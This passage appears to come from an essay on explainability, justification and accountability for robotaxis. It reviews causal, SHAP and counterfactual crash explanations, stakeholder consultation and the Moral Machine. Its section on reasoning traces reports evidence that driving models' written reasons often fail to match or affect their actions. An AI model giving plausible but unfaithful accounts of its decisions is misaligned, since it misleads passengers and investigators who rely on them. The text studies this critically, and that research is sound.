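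From these they derived 19 criteria, covering seven stages of a system's life from identifying hazards to investigating incidents, and scored six classes of method against each. One criterion is that the output should contain a directed causal path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. A method satisfies this criterion if its output inherently has arrows, partly satisfies it if its output only implies a direction, and fails if its output cannot represent direction. The scores reflect only the type of output, not whether its content is right.

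| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasoning trace | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Priyadershi and colleagues compared methods at each stage by giving two points for each criterion a method satisfied and one for each it partly satisfied. For hazard identification, which has four criteria, the structural causal model got all 8 points and the best non-causal method, counterfactual explanation, got 3, a gap of 62.5% of the available points. The gap was 50% for incident investigation and for data management. Priyadershi and colleagues take a gap of at least 30% to show that a stage needs a causal method, and all three stages still met that threshold when they lowered any single score by one step. At the other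 four stages, non-causal methods did as well as causal ones or better.

These results depend heavily on how one reads the standards. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a cause-and-effect chain, which an engineer might take to mean a well-reasoned account of what led to what. Priyadershi and colleagues take causal evidence to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would give criteria more neutral between methods. Under their reading, a ranked list fails some of the criteria by definition. They also did the scoring themselves and have not yet brought in the two or three outside raters they plan to use.

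They then tried three of the six methods on a real system, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and produces a driving path and a short written reason. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips, first as recorded and then with seven kinds of disturbance at various strengths: added brightness, darkness, noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a partly blocked sensor. This gave 79,840 rows of data. Because they had added the disturbances themselves, they knew what had gone wrong.

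SHAP often failed to identify the active disturbance in silent failures, cases in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the written reason stayed the same. In the silent failures the researchers could match, SHAP placed the disturbance among its top five factors only 52.9% of the time. This may be partly because SHAP was ranking the factors in a separate statistical model of how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation.

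The structural causal model was no better at identifying the true causes, although it scored highly in the table. With the threshold the researchers chose for statistical evidence, the learned diagram connected only three of the seven disturbances to the path: brightness, darkness and noise. Fog appeared when they relaxed the threshold to the conventional 0.05, but the other three never did. Yet comparing clean clips with disturbed ones showed an effect for all seven, so the arrows are missing because the algorithm's statistical test is weak. Priyadershi and colleagues class this comparison as correlational, which seems ungenerous, because they applied the disturbances themselves and so came close to running an experiment. A crash investigator, however, would usually have only the disturbed recording, with no clean one to compare it with.

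In one of the silent failures, the image was over-bright and the car's path moved by 32 metres as it slowly approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, below several features of the path's shape and the scene. The causal model singled out a variable further downstream, which was a symptom of the disturbance. When the researchers used such downstream signals to diagnose disturbances in general, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common disturbance.

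All four authors work for NVIDIA, which supplies driving software and hardware to carmakers, and the experiment used the company's data and only one of its models. They say that the criteria and scores do not depend on any NVIDIA product, and the results do not reflect well on the approach they recommend. They describe the experiment as a sanity check of output types and leave the accuracy of causal explanations as an open problem. For now, they suggest using SHAP to identify possible causes to investigate, provided that its list is not presented as causal evidence.

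### Which obstacles caused the crash

A causal model learned from thousands of clips describes what tends to cause what, but after a crash, people want to know what caused that particular crash. The theory of actual causality deals with single events like this. It is designed to handle cases like the lorry and the solid line, where removing one cause at a time would miss both.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied the theory of actual causality to a simulated car that steers around obstacles using a neural network and a laser scanner. They treated the network as a black box and looked for a sufficient explanation of each crash. This is a set of obstacles that would cause the same crash if they were the only ones on the track, but would not if any one of them were removed.

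If the car crashes early, obstacles it never saw cannot be part of the explanation. The obstacles in the explanation must also produce the same crash, meaning that the car hits the same obstacle. In one of the paper's examples, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but into something else, so the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash. The shape of the track stays fixed throughout, so a crash caused mainly by a difficult bend is still explained in terms of obstacles.

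The surest way to find the smallest explanation is to simulate every combination of the obstacles the car saw. Ten obstacles have 1,024 combinations, and each additional obstacle doubles the number. A second algorithm first removes obstacles at random a few hundred times and records which removals change the outcome. It then gives each obstacle a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group containing it whose removal changed the outcome. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone is enough, and 0.5 if one other obstacle must be removed with it. The algorithm puts the obstacles back on an empty track in descending order of responsibility until the crash reappears, and can then trim the set by testing its subsets.

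Elimelech and colleagues tested the exhaustive search and the shortcut algorithm on 32 crashes in a simulator called LiteRacer, with 6 to 15 obstacles on the track. The smallest explanations typically contained two or three obstacles. Without trimming, the shortcut returned sets with median sizes between 5 and 9.5, and with trimming it matched the exhaustive search. For 15 obstacles, it needed a median of 399 simulations, including 200 initial random trials, against 1,152 for the exhaustive search. For 6 obstacles it was slower, at 237 against 64, and with only 100 random trials it was slightly slower even for 15. The shortcut is therefore faster only in crowded scenes and with enough random trials.

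Engineers can use a sufficient explanation to reproduce a crash when crashes are rare and they want more examples to study, but it doesn't show them how to prevent the crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a necessary explanation as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene would avoid the crash. In the paper's example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient to cause this crash, but removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent it because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together does prevent it.

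These two definitions can distinguish the two cars that SHAP could not. For the car that waits if there is either a solid line or a lorry, each factor is a sufficient explanation by itself, and the only necessary explanation consists of both. For the car that waits only if there are both, each factor is a necessary explanation by itself, and the only sufficient explanation consists of both.

Yaacov and colleagues tested a responsibility-guided search for necessary explanations on 15 track layouts, each with 15 to 19 obstacles and 100 crashes. Twelve layouts were in LiteRacer and three were in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator. They did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car had hit, since that would be a trivial answer. The guided search needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive one in every setting. The reduction was large on one LiteRacer track, from 442 simulations to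 161, but small on a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, from 340 to 324.

They also used the explanations to generate counterfactuals, by moving only the obstacles identified in a necessary explanation. With 400 simulations per crash, this method produced crash-free scenes more often in MetaDrive than random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns a model of when the system fails. In LiteRacer, the new method and random changes both succeeded every time. The new method's scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting, so they contained fewer changes unrelated to the crash.

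There is good reason to consider these explanations faithful, because each one comes from rerunning the actual controller in an altered scene. However, they are only as reliable as the simulator. Real cyclists are not fixed obstacles, and removing one would change how nearby drivers behave. The explanations also cover only what the car's sensors detect, so they can show that obstacles 1 and 3 together made the difference, but not how the network used them. "Responsibility" here measures causation, not blame, so a pedestrian standing lawfully on a crossing could have a score of 1.

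### Reasons the car writes for itself

A reasoning trace seems to avoid these difficulties, since it comes from the same model that drives. Patapati and colleagues describe XYZ-Drive, which takes a front-camera image, a map of the surroundings and the next point on the route, and produces steering, speed and a short written reason in a single pass through the network. They argue that this eliminates mismatches between the action and the explanation.

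The system designed by Patapati and colleagues doesn't guarantee that its written reasons match its driving decisions. A small network reads the steering and speed from one place in the large model's output, and the written reason starts from another. The training objective they give rewards imitating expert driving, steering smoothly and avoiding collisions, but has no term for whether the reason matches the action. A separate collision monitor can also override the steering, and the text then explains a command the car did not carry out. They removed or altered many parts of the system to see how its driving would change, but did not test whether the reasons were true.

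The problem can begin earlier, in the examples that teach a model to give reasons. Human drivers seldom record why they braked, so developers have a larger "teacher" model write reasons for recorded drives, commonly showing it the path the car went on to take. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, suspected that the teacher would then work backwards from that path.

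They chose 100 scenes in which the car braked hard, stopped or turned sharply, and had the same teacher write about each one twice. The instructions and images were identical, except that one version also included ten points along the car's future path. Two people then rated the 200 texts without knowing which version they were reading. The raters recorded a severe hallucination, meaning a consequential invention such as a nonexistent road sign, in 50% of ratings for texts written with the future path and 29% for texts written without it. In direct comparisons, they preferred the text written without the future path 121 times out of 200 and the other text 48 times, with 31 ties.

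The study was small, with two raters and 100 deliberately difficult scenes, but the comparison is clean because only the future path differed. Even the better arrangement produced severe inventions in more than a quarter of ratings. Any model trained on such texts will learn to give whatever reason sounds right for the manoeuvre.

Huang and colleagues make the model commit to a decision before they show it six possible paths and ask which one matches. With this method, a small model picked the path from the recording 56.6% of the time, compared with 28.1% when it saw the six paths from the start. When they trained it with rewards for picking correctly, its accuracy rose to 76.4%, but the score for its reasoning quality barely changed, from 0.431 to 0.442 out of 1. The reasoning score reached 0.658 only when they also rewarded reasoning that met a checklist for each scene.

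Even the improved score measures how well the reasons fit the scene, not whether they affected the path. Testing for an effect requires changing the reasons and observing how the driving changes. Song and colleagues did a version of this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025). They trained models to write out their reasoning before planning a path, then removed different parts of the information. Planning became much worse without the data on the car's own motion and its route, but changed only slightly without the written reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning was probably a by-product of training and not a step in planning the path.

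The NVIDIA experiment supports the same conclusion, though it did not alter the reasons directly. Among 19,461 disturbed cases in which the path moved unusually far, some part of the written reason changed in only 48.4%. In the rest, the path was substantially different but the reason stayed the same. Priyadershi and colleagues also cite an earlier NVIDIA paper that found a correlation of 0.99 between the consistency of the text and the safety of the path. Such a high overall correlation can coexist with many individual mismatches, so a passenger cannot use it to confirm the explanation for a particular trip.

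This evidence doesn't prove that reasoning traces never affect the driving. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether language models' output is faithful to the reasoning they present. The answer may well differ between driving models. A company that wants to rely on its model's traces could test them by replacing "cyclist ahead" with "road clear" and checking whether the car's path changes. If it does, the text affects the driving, although it may leave out other influences.

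### What explanations do to people

Research on how people react to a car's explanations is older than most of these methods. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo and colleagues (2015) put drivers in a simulator with automatic braking and varied the message they heard before the car acted. Messages that described only the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. They drove most safely when they heard both, but also felt worse. These drivers could act on the message because they could still take the wheel, whereas a robotaxi passenger can do little with an explanation except decide how far to trust the car.

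People tend to agree that an explanation is needed after a near-crash but feel less need for one in ordinary driving, according to earlier research reported by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. The paper also reports an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues in which explanations of why the car had not done something else helped people's understanding most.

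People also like explanations that give a purpose, such as "It waited to keep the cyclist safe." In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025), Gyevnar and colleagues had one group of participants explain what vehicles did in various driving scenes and another group rate the explanations. The raters judged explanations that gave a goal to be better than counterfactual ones, and the best predictor of an explanation's perceived quality was how much it seemed to be about purpose.

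An explanation that cites a goal, such as protecting cyclists, could be faithful for some cars. An agent program that stores that goal, or a planner that gives risk a large weight, contains something an engineer can identify and test. An end-to-end model that has learned to imitate human drivers may contain no such goal or weight. The explanation people like best may therefore be one that a company is least able to back up, and a company that chose its explanations by passenger ratings would have no reason to notice the problem.

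When people notice that a car's explanations are wrong, they lose some confidence in the car. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated drives with explanations that were sometimes mistaken. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. They also lowered people's opinion of the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. An explanation that sounds right may well make the same driving seem better, whether or not it is true.

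Passengers can check an explanation only against what they can see. They will notice if the car mentions a pedestrian who is not there, as Huang and colleagues' raters could notice an invented road sign. But if the car mentions a centre line that is there, they cannot tell whether the line affected the network's decision. Better training may remove the visible errors first, because raters mark those down, and the remaining false explanations would then be the convincing ones.

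*Cars that Explain*, an article on a research group's blog, argues for cars that discuss their decisions with passengers. In one example, a car turns left at a junction although another vehicle is approaching with priority. The passenger asks how that could be safe, and the car replies that an oncoming vehicle was giving way to the one with priority, which left enough time to turn. This should reassure the passenger if the software really did predict that, but a car that had failed to detect the approaching vehicle could give the same explanation afterwards. The article says explanations must be faithful to the process they describe, because otherwise they mislead. It also cites research in which an explanation combined with an expression of regret restored trust after a failure. This is useful for a company that has found and fixed the fault, but a company could use the same technique without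 having done either.

Some cars deserve less trust, so an explanation should not always increase it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car made its limitations clear. A study of explanations could measure this adjustment by asking people to predict what the car will do next. After reading that the car waited because of the solid line, the passenger would predict that it will also wait on a straight road with a solid line. The researchers could then run the software on that road. If the car pulls out, the explanation has misled the passenger, even if he rated it highly.

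## What justification adds to explanation

A taxi driver stays behind a cyclist on a narrow road to run up the fare. He hasn't noticed that a van is coming the other way. His greed explains why he waits, but the van makes waiting right. Philosophers call the first an explanatory reason and the second a justifying, or normative, reason. A better driver would wait because she had seen the van, which would then both explain and justify her decision.

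A robotaxi probably has no reasons of its own for what it does. An engineer can explain its behaviour by its causes, such as the weight its planner gives to risk. A van that makes overtaking dangerous is still a justifying reason not to overtake, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The car can therefore do the right thing without understanding why it is right. Some philosophers and lawyers think the car's designers can supply the missing understanding, while others want to build something like it into the car.

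In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli observes that most research on explainable AI aims to help people assess whether a decision is justified. An explanation helps with that, but even a complete one may not settle whether the decision is justified.

### A bad rule and an unreadable network

A company's cars might leave cyclists 1.5 metres in districts where residents often complain and 0.8 metres everywhere else. If a cyclist in a district with few complaints asked why a car came so close, the engineers could replay the decision, infer it from the rule, and confirm that the district made the difference by changing it in the recording. They could then send her a complete and faithful explanation. The pass would still be unjustified, because the room a cyclist needs doesn't depend on how often residents complain.

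The company could also tell her, truthfully, that the car would have left more room one street further north. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object that counterfactual explanations like this identify the features that affected one decision without justifying their use. A single explanation also can't reveal a pattern. A lender's software may never use race but rely on postcodes, which can stand in for it, so no explanation of a refused loan will mention race. Conversely, an applicant who learns that the lender would have decided differently if he had been of another race may wrongly conclude that the software is unfair, when its designers included race to make its predictions fairer. Telling these cases apart requires looking at many decisions. A map of the robotaxi company's close passes by district would reveal more than any number of individual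 letters.

Suppose a car is run by an end-to-end model that nobody can interpret. It slows behind a cyclist beside a row of parked cars, waits for a gap in the traffic and passes her with two metres to spare. A car door opens, she swerves, and the extra room keeps her safe. A driving instructor would approve of the manoeuvre but, like the greedy driver's, it may have been right by luck.

The company has to justify putting that network on the road, and overtaking one cyclist safely is very little evidence. If the network had overtaken 100,000 cyclists on many kinds of road and left enough room for all but 20 of them, the company would have a much better case, even though it still couldn't say how the network did it.

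### Justifying the design

Loi and colleagues think a company can justify software nobody can read by making its design public, which they call design publicity. This has four parts. The company states the system's goals and the moral limits on them (value transparency), how it turned these into something measurable (translation transparency), and how well the system performs and how it was tested (performance transparency). It also proves that it applies the same system to every case (consistency transparency).

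In their example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep terrorists out. The vendor treats turning away an innocent fan and letting in a terrorist as equally bad, so it trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible. If the vendor publishes this seemingly technical choice, a security expert can object that letting in a terrorist is far worse. The comparable choice for a robotaxi company would be how much to delay a passenger to reduce the risk to a cyclist.

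Loi and colleagues consider all of the system's decisions justified, including the mistaken ones, if its goals are worth pursuing, it achieves them well enough and the company applies it consistently. They borrow this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's shares of wealth are just if they result from just institutions, whatever those shares are. In one of their examples, a hospital allocates scarce treatment by lottery, and the results are fair until somebody overrides the software for the head physician's son. A random choice can therefore be justified, although Dignum thought that leaving a decision to chance ruled out accountability.

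In the earlier case, a sensor error brought the car within 1.1 metres of the cyclist, which broke the company's own requirement. Awkwardly, on this view the pass might still count as justified if the company had published its error rate and the rate was acceptable. Loi and colleagues' reasons for tolerating mistakes fit lending better than driving. Nobody can be certain who will repay a loan, partly because that depends on choices the borrower has yet to make, but a better sensor might have measured the cyclist's position correctly. The company would have to defend not buying one. Even if it succeeded, it would still have to work out what it owed the person who suffered from the error.

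Consistency is also harder to maintain when a fleet's software keeps changing, since the vehicles may treat the same cyclist differently from one day to the next. Loi and colleagues want companies to announce such changes and justify them by a considerable improvement in performance.

Selbst and Barocas (2018) reach a similar position from law in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules people can't follow even when they can inspect them, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they make sense. One of their examples is a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. The rule is clear, but it may reflect something about those employees or may be a coincidence. People tend to supply their own explanation, perhaps that such employees take more trouble over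 their choices, and it can be convincing even when it is wrong.

An engineer could face the same difficulty if she found that a driving network leaves cyclists more room on streets with trees. Perhaps those streets have more hidden driveways, or perhaps the drivers recorded in leafy suburbs were less rushed. She could discard every pattern she can't make sense of, but Selbst and Barocas point out that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns people would not have thought of. But if she keeps every pattern that isn't obviously wrong, she will keep some that are spurious.

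Their solution is to have developers justify the model. An explanation of how the model works can show what its rules are, but the people who built it have to explain why those are the rules. Developers should therefore document the values and constraints they started from, how these shaped the model, how its outputs feed into final decisions, and which alternatives they rejected. A lender that trains a model to predict defaults has made a different choice from one that trains it to predict profit. Likewise, a company that trains a car to imitate human drivers has chosen not to hold it to a stricter standard, and nobody could learn from the finished network whether the company ever considered one.

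Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, distinguishes whether a system follows its rules from whether they are the right rules, and uses the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 to show what happens when nobody asks the second question. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, backup software crashed when it tried to store a number in a format too small for it. The active copy, running the same calculation, crashed almost immediately afterwards, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Investigators could explain the failure step by step. But the calculation served no purpose after lift-off, and the inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed the decision to leave it running. Kroll argues that accountability requires records both of how a system operated and of how people created it.

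Records also help when someone contests a decision. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou, Dignum et al. (2020) point out that people can learn why a system made a decision without learning whether it broke any rules. They want organisations to specify the relevant rules precisely in a "compliance contract" and to check contested decisions against it, using the recorded inputs and the software version in use at the time. This check would quickly expose the 1.1-metre pass. It would also clear the 0.8-metre pass in the quiet district if the company had put that rule in its contract.

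Publishing all this material may still not help the cyclist. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines moral transparency relative to an audience. That audience must be able to get and understand enough information to say how a system supports or conflicts with the values at stake. A safety file that satisfies an inspector could fail this test for almost all cyclists.

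### Machines that give moral reasons

Even excellent design documents don't establish that the values in them influenced a particular decision the car made. Dignum's artificial moral agent is attractive for this reason, since it would weigh moral reasons itself. Speith (2023) argues in *Building Bridges for Better Machines* that machine ethics, which restricts machines to morally acceptable behaviour, works well only in combination with explainability. In his proposed framework, a machine uses moral principles to identify the permissible options and reaches its decision through arguments that can also form the basis of its explanation. If a car built this way waited because the cyclist might swerve, that possibility would both lead to the decision and help justify it, as it did for the better driver.

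Speith had earlier argued, with Baum, Mantel and Schmidt in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that a person who makes decisions with a machine's advice can be responsible for a decision only if she knows enough about what she is doing. The machine should therefore give her the reasons for its recommendation, especially when she disagrees with it. This argument applies well to a remote operator whom the car asks for permission to cross the centre line, but less well to a car that decides alone in a fraction of a second, because nobody can consider its reasons until afterwards.

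A machine that acted on moral reasons would be less likely than the unreadable network to do the right thing only by luck, but it would do no better than the network if its rule were bad. A car could reason correctly from the principle that people who don't complain need less room, and cite that principle to the cyclist. Somebody would still have to justify the principle, so even this approach depends on justifying the design.

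The machine's stated reasons might also differ from the actual reasons for its decision. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the usual algorithms for explaining a decision after the event "insincere-by-design". Moral language would make the problem worse, because a statement such as "The car waited to protect you" sounds like both an explanation and a justification but may be neither.

### Behaviour that responds to reasons

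A car might not need moral reasons of its own if its behaviour responds to the reasons people have. This idea underlies tracking, one of two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) summarises tracking as requiring a system to follow the human moral reasons relevant to its decision, and the other condition, tracing, as requiring somebody to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world.

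An engineer can test for tracking by changing the reasons and observing the car. If the wind strengthens, a careful person would leave the cyclist more room or stay behind her, so the car should too. If an ambulance approaches from behind, the car should pull over, but it shouldn't squeeze past the cyclist merely because the passenger is impatient. Engineers can run these tests on an end-to-end model even if they can't interpret it. A car that always leaves 1.5 metres would fail the wind test, even though its rule is easy to understand. The tests also have to vary independently any circumstances that usually occur together, such as bends and solid centre lines.

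Deciding whose reasons the car should track is harder. The passenger has a reason to hurry and the cyclist has a reason to want more room, and the tracking condition does not specify how much weight each reason should get. Loi and colleagues add that the engineers and the company using the system should have the same goals. If engineers built a cautious car and the operator later retuned it for speed, it would be hard to say whose reasons the car was following, or who should be held accountable for them.

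### Who can demand a justification

In Bovens's definition of accountability, the person demanding an answer is part of a forum that questions and judges an actor and can impose consequences. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren describe three phases of this process. The actor gives an account, the two sides debate it, and the forum reaches a judgement. If the company tells the cyclist in the quiet district about its rule, she can ask during the debate why it has that rule.

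The forum may impose consequences other than punishment, such as requiring the actor to put the failure right, pay compensation, or guarantee that it won't happen again. A cyclist who rides the same road every day may care most about the guarantee. Bovens, whom Cranefield and Oren quote, gives public accountability three purposes: to provide democratic control of government, prevent concentrations of power, and help public bodies learn.

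Cranefield and Oren ask what it would take for a software agent to participate in this relationship, giving accounts and demanding them from others. In their fictional example, robots and drones bring relief after an earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map and arrives hours late. By then, the wounded are in worse condition. The human operator asks why the robot did not request a new aerial survey. It replies that its rules allow this only for high-priority missions when the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour for earthquakes and has the mapping drones fly more often, postponing their maintenance. Several drones later break down, and the operator has to answer to a supervisor for failing to consult a technician.

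The supply robot followed its rule and explained this correctly, but the operator decided that the rule was wrong for an earthquake. A forum can add this kind of judgment to a derivation. Punishing the robot would have been pointless, but changing its rules was a real consequence. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reports a view that machines can be accountable in this sense without being responsible for anything, because people can modify or delete them. The operator also had to answer in turn, which shows that software agents can take part without people escaping accountability, although the wounded never get to question anyone.

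Lechterman describes the same gap at the World Bank, which researchers found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A robotaxi company could similarly answer every question from its regulator and none from the cyclist. Lechterman cites Dignum as an example of scholars who roughly equate accountability with being justifiable to everyone concerned. He sees accountability more narrowly, as mainly a way to check whether conduct met a standard people have already agreed on. If he is right, even a powerful forum needs to get its standard for overtaking cyclists from somewhere else.

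### How explanations can shift blame

Lima and colleagues warn that explanations can make it harder to hold the right people to account. Blame is partly a response to somebody's reasons, so a machine that appears to give reasons may seem a suitable target for blame. Explanations may also make the machine seem more capable and its actions more deliberate, and both perceptions tend to increase blame. For example, a cyclist who is told that "the car judged that it had enough room" may become angry with the car.

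She may also blame herself. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to give people some control by telling them what would have changed the decision. If the company writes that the car would have waited if she had been riding 20 centimetres further out, she may conclude that she should have ridden there, although she had no way of knowing this and no influence over the rule. The company chooses which true statement to send her, and it has an obvious interest in sending one about her riding.

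The evidence for this objection is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed machines for harm, including in cases involving autonomous vehicles, but these studies do not compare machines that explain themselves with machines that don't. They present the extra blame as likely but not yet measured directly. A court could also ignore public opinion and hold the company liable, though Lima and colleagues worry that this would make people less willing to adopt useful technology.

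They don't propose abandoning explanations, but they prefer models that people can understand from the start, thorough records of human decisions from a system's commissioning to its investigation, and binding regulation. When an explanation after the event is necessary, it should not present the algorithm as the one that acted. The company could write, "We set the minimum gap at 1.5 metres, and our sensors misjudged your position." This gives as much information about the pass as "The car judged that it had enough room", and it names the party accountable for it.

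A regulator can insist on this as well. When Air Berlin went bankrupt, Lufthansa's automated pricing raised fares by up to 30%, and the airline first responded that the algorithm had acted autonomously. According to Aler Tubella and colleagues, the German regulator cleared Lufthansa of wrongdoing but said it made no difference whether an algorithm had set the prices. The regulator's position seems the best reply to the objection because it gives companies little legal advantage in blaming their software, though it wouldn't stop the cyclist from blaming herself.

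### From justification to consultation

When a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist, she bears part of the risk but gets none of the benefit of the trip. To justify this to her, the company needs reasons she could accept. What she could accept depends partly on what she values and on what a close pass is like from a bicycle. The engineers may not know either without asking, so they should consult cyclists before they set the passing distance.

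The argument's first assumption is that each person who bears the risk is owed a justification. This is the central idea of contractualism, whose best-known defender, T. M. Scanlon, holds that conduct is wrong if principles nobody could reasonably reject would rule it out. Utilitarians disagree because they think a passing distance is right if it has the best overall consequences. On their view, one person's objection matters only as much as the harm to that person, so the benefit of enough passengers saving enough time could outweigh that person's fear.

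Even contractualists could challenge the step from what she could accept to what she actually says. Scanlon's test is whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, and a cyclist who demanded ten metres on every road would be unreasonable. A thoughtful engineer might work out, without meeting any cyclists, what they could reasonably reject. Loi and colleagues also judge systems from an impersonal standpoint, which they think individuals can adopt, although they want the public to be able to debate and revise the design.

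Where the law fixes a passing distance, a company might object with some force that the cyclist has already had her say, by voting for the legislators who wrote it. But legislators often can't agree on details, and as Kroll notes, they may reach a consensus only by staying vague or leaving the specifics to regulators and courts. If the law requires only that drivers leave enough room, somebody has to choose the distance. Safety engineers could estimate the risk of a collision at each distance, but they couldn't work out from those estimates how much delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk, or whether frightening someone counts as harm.

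Consultation is probably worthwhile even for people who reject the contractualist premise, since a utilitarian also needs to know how badly a close pass frightens cyclists and how many of them give up riding because of it. The two views differ on how the company should act on the answers. A utilitarian would weigh them against the passengers' time and may decide against the cyclists, whereas a contractualist would hold that a reasonable objection from the cyclists can rule out a passing distance that every passenger prefers.

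## Asking stakeholders what they value

Suppose the robotaxi company consults cyclists before setting a passing distance by sending a survey to everyone who has its app. Many of its customers also ride bicycles, so their answers may be useful. But the woman the car frightened has never taken a robotaxi and won't receive the survey. The ten-year-old who cycles to school on the same road won't receive it either. Even a survey of cyclists would miss the neighbour who gave up cycling last year because cars kept passing too close.

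### Who the stakeholders are

The cyclist, the ten-year-old and the neighbour are all stakeholders, because the cars affect them whether or not they ever ride in one. Designers usually define stakeholders by their roles. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect ones, who seldom do but are affected by it, in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*. By this definition the passenger is a direct stakeholder and the cyclist an indirect one, even though the passenger may be asleep while the cyclist is trying not to fall.

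One person can have several roles and want different things in each. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) argue in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* that fully automated cars could give independent transport to people who cannot drive because of disability or old age. They doubt this will happen if carmakers develop the technology for wealthy, able-bodied drivers. A blind man may want a robotaxi to take him to hospital, and as a pedestrian he may also want to hear it coming when he crosses the road. If the company asks him only about booking and boarding, it won't learn what he wants as a pedestrian. Residents who never ride in the cars may also be affected by empty ones circling their street.

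Some stakeholders need others to speak for them. A ten-year-old cyclist can say which junctions scare him, but he can't compare estimates of collision risk. A good representative would know his situation, answer to him or his family, and have no strong interest that conflicts with his. Few people meet all three conditions. His parents care about his safety, but they may also drive to work on the same road and resent getting stuck behind bicycles. A cycling club has no such conflict, but its members are probably confident riders who have forgotten what a close pass feels like to a child.

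Representatives can also be hard to find. In *Organizing a Collaborative Development of Technological Design Requirements Using a Constructive Dialogue*, Flipse and Puylaert (2017) divided the stakeholders in automated cars into manufacturers, governments, likely customers and "non-consumers" such as cyclists and owners of ordinary cars. They interviewed representatives of all four groups and two experts, and grouped the answers into seven values. They added an eighth, security against hacking and theft, because it appeared often in the literature, although no interviewee had raised it. In a survey, 144 people each divided 80 points among the eight values. Safety came first in every group except the manufacturers, but only seven manufacturers took part and they disagreed widely.

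Flipse and Puylaert then held workshops to turn the values into design requirements. They could not find representatives of the four groups who were able and willing to attend, so engineering students and graduates stood in for them. The stand-ins agreed on safety almost at once, which is weak evidence that manufacturers and cyclists would do the same. Flipse and Puylaert say they were testing a procedure and make no claim for the results, but a company that used the same stand-ins to set a passing distance would have consulted only engineers.

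### Choosing whom to kill

The best-known attempt to ask the public how self-driving cars should behave is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Each dilemma had two possible outcomes, such as hitting the pedestrians ahead or swerving into a barrier and killing the passengers. The site randomly varied the victims' number, age, sex, apparent social status and other features. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied between regions, and the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

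The visitors were volunteers, and those who gave personal details were disproportionately young, educated men. A larger problem is that the visitors gave choices without reasons. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that someone might spare a child because children are less able to jump out of the way, or because a child has had less of a life. Only the first reason also supports sparing a frail eighty-year-old, who can't jump out of the way either.

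Gros and colleagues also object that the random comparisons make it hard to see how much each feature mattered. This seems unfair, because random variation lets researchers estimate the average effect of each feature. Their other complaints are better founded. The researchers chose the features, visitors could not add any, and a forced choice between two deaths may lead people to express a preference they would not want built into a car. In any case, the answers cannot be used to work out how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

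### The same people on ordinary driving

Gros and colleagues wanted to find out which considerations should enter into a car's decisions. They represent those decisions as a weighted sum, like the weighted planner's, so someone has to choose the considerations before anyone can debate their weights.

The researchers took their initial list from medical ethics, where doctors have rules for allocating scarce treatment. The list included physical and psychological harm, a person's vulnerability, whether that person caused the danger, and "fair innings", the idea that everyone deserves a chance at a certain length of life. It also included some controversial candidates, such as social status and a lottery, so that participants could reject them. For cars, the researchers added the legality of the manoeuvre, arrival time and damage to the vehicle.

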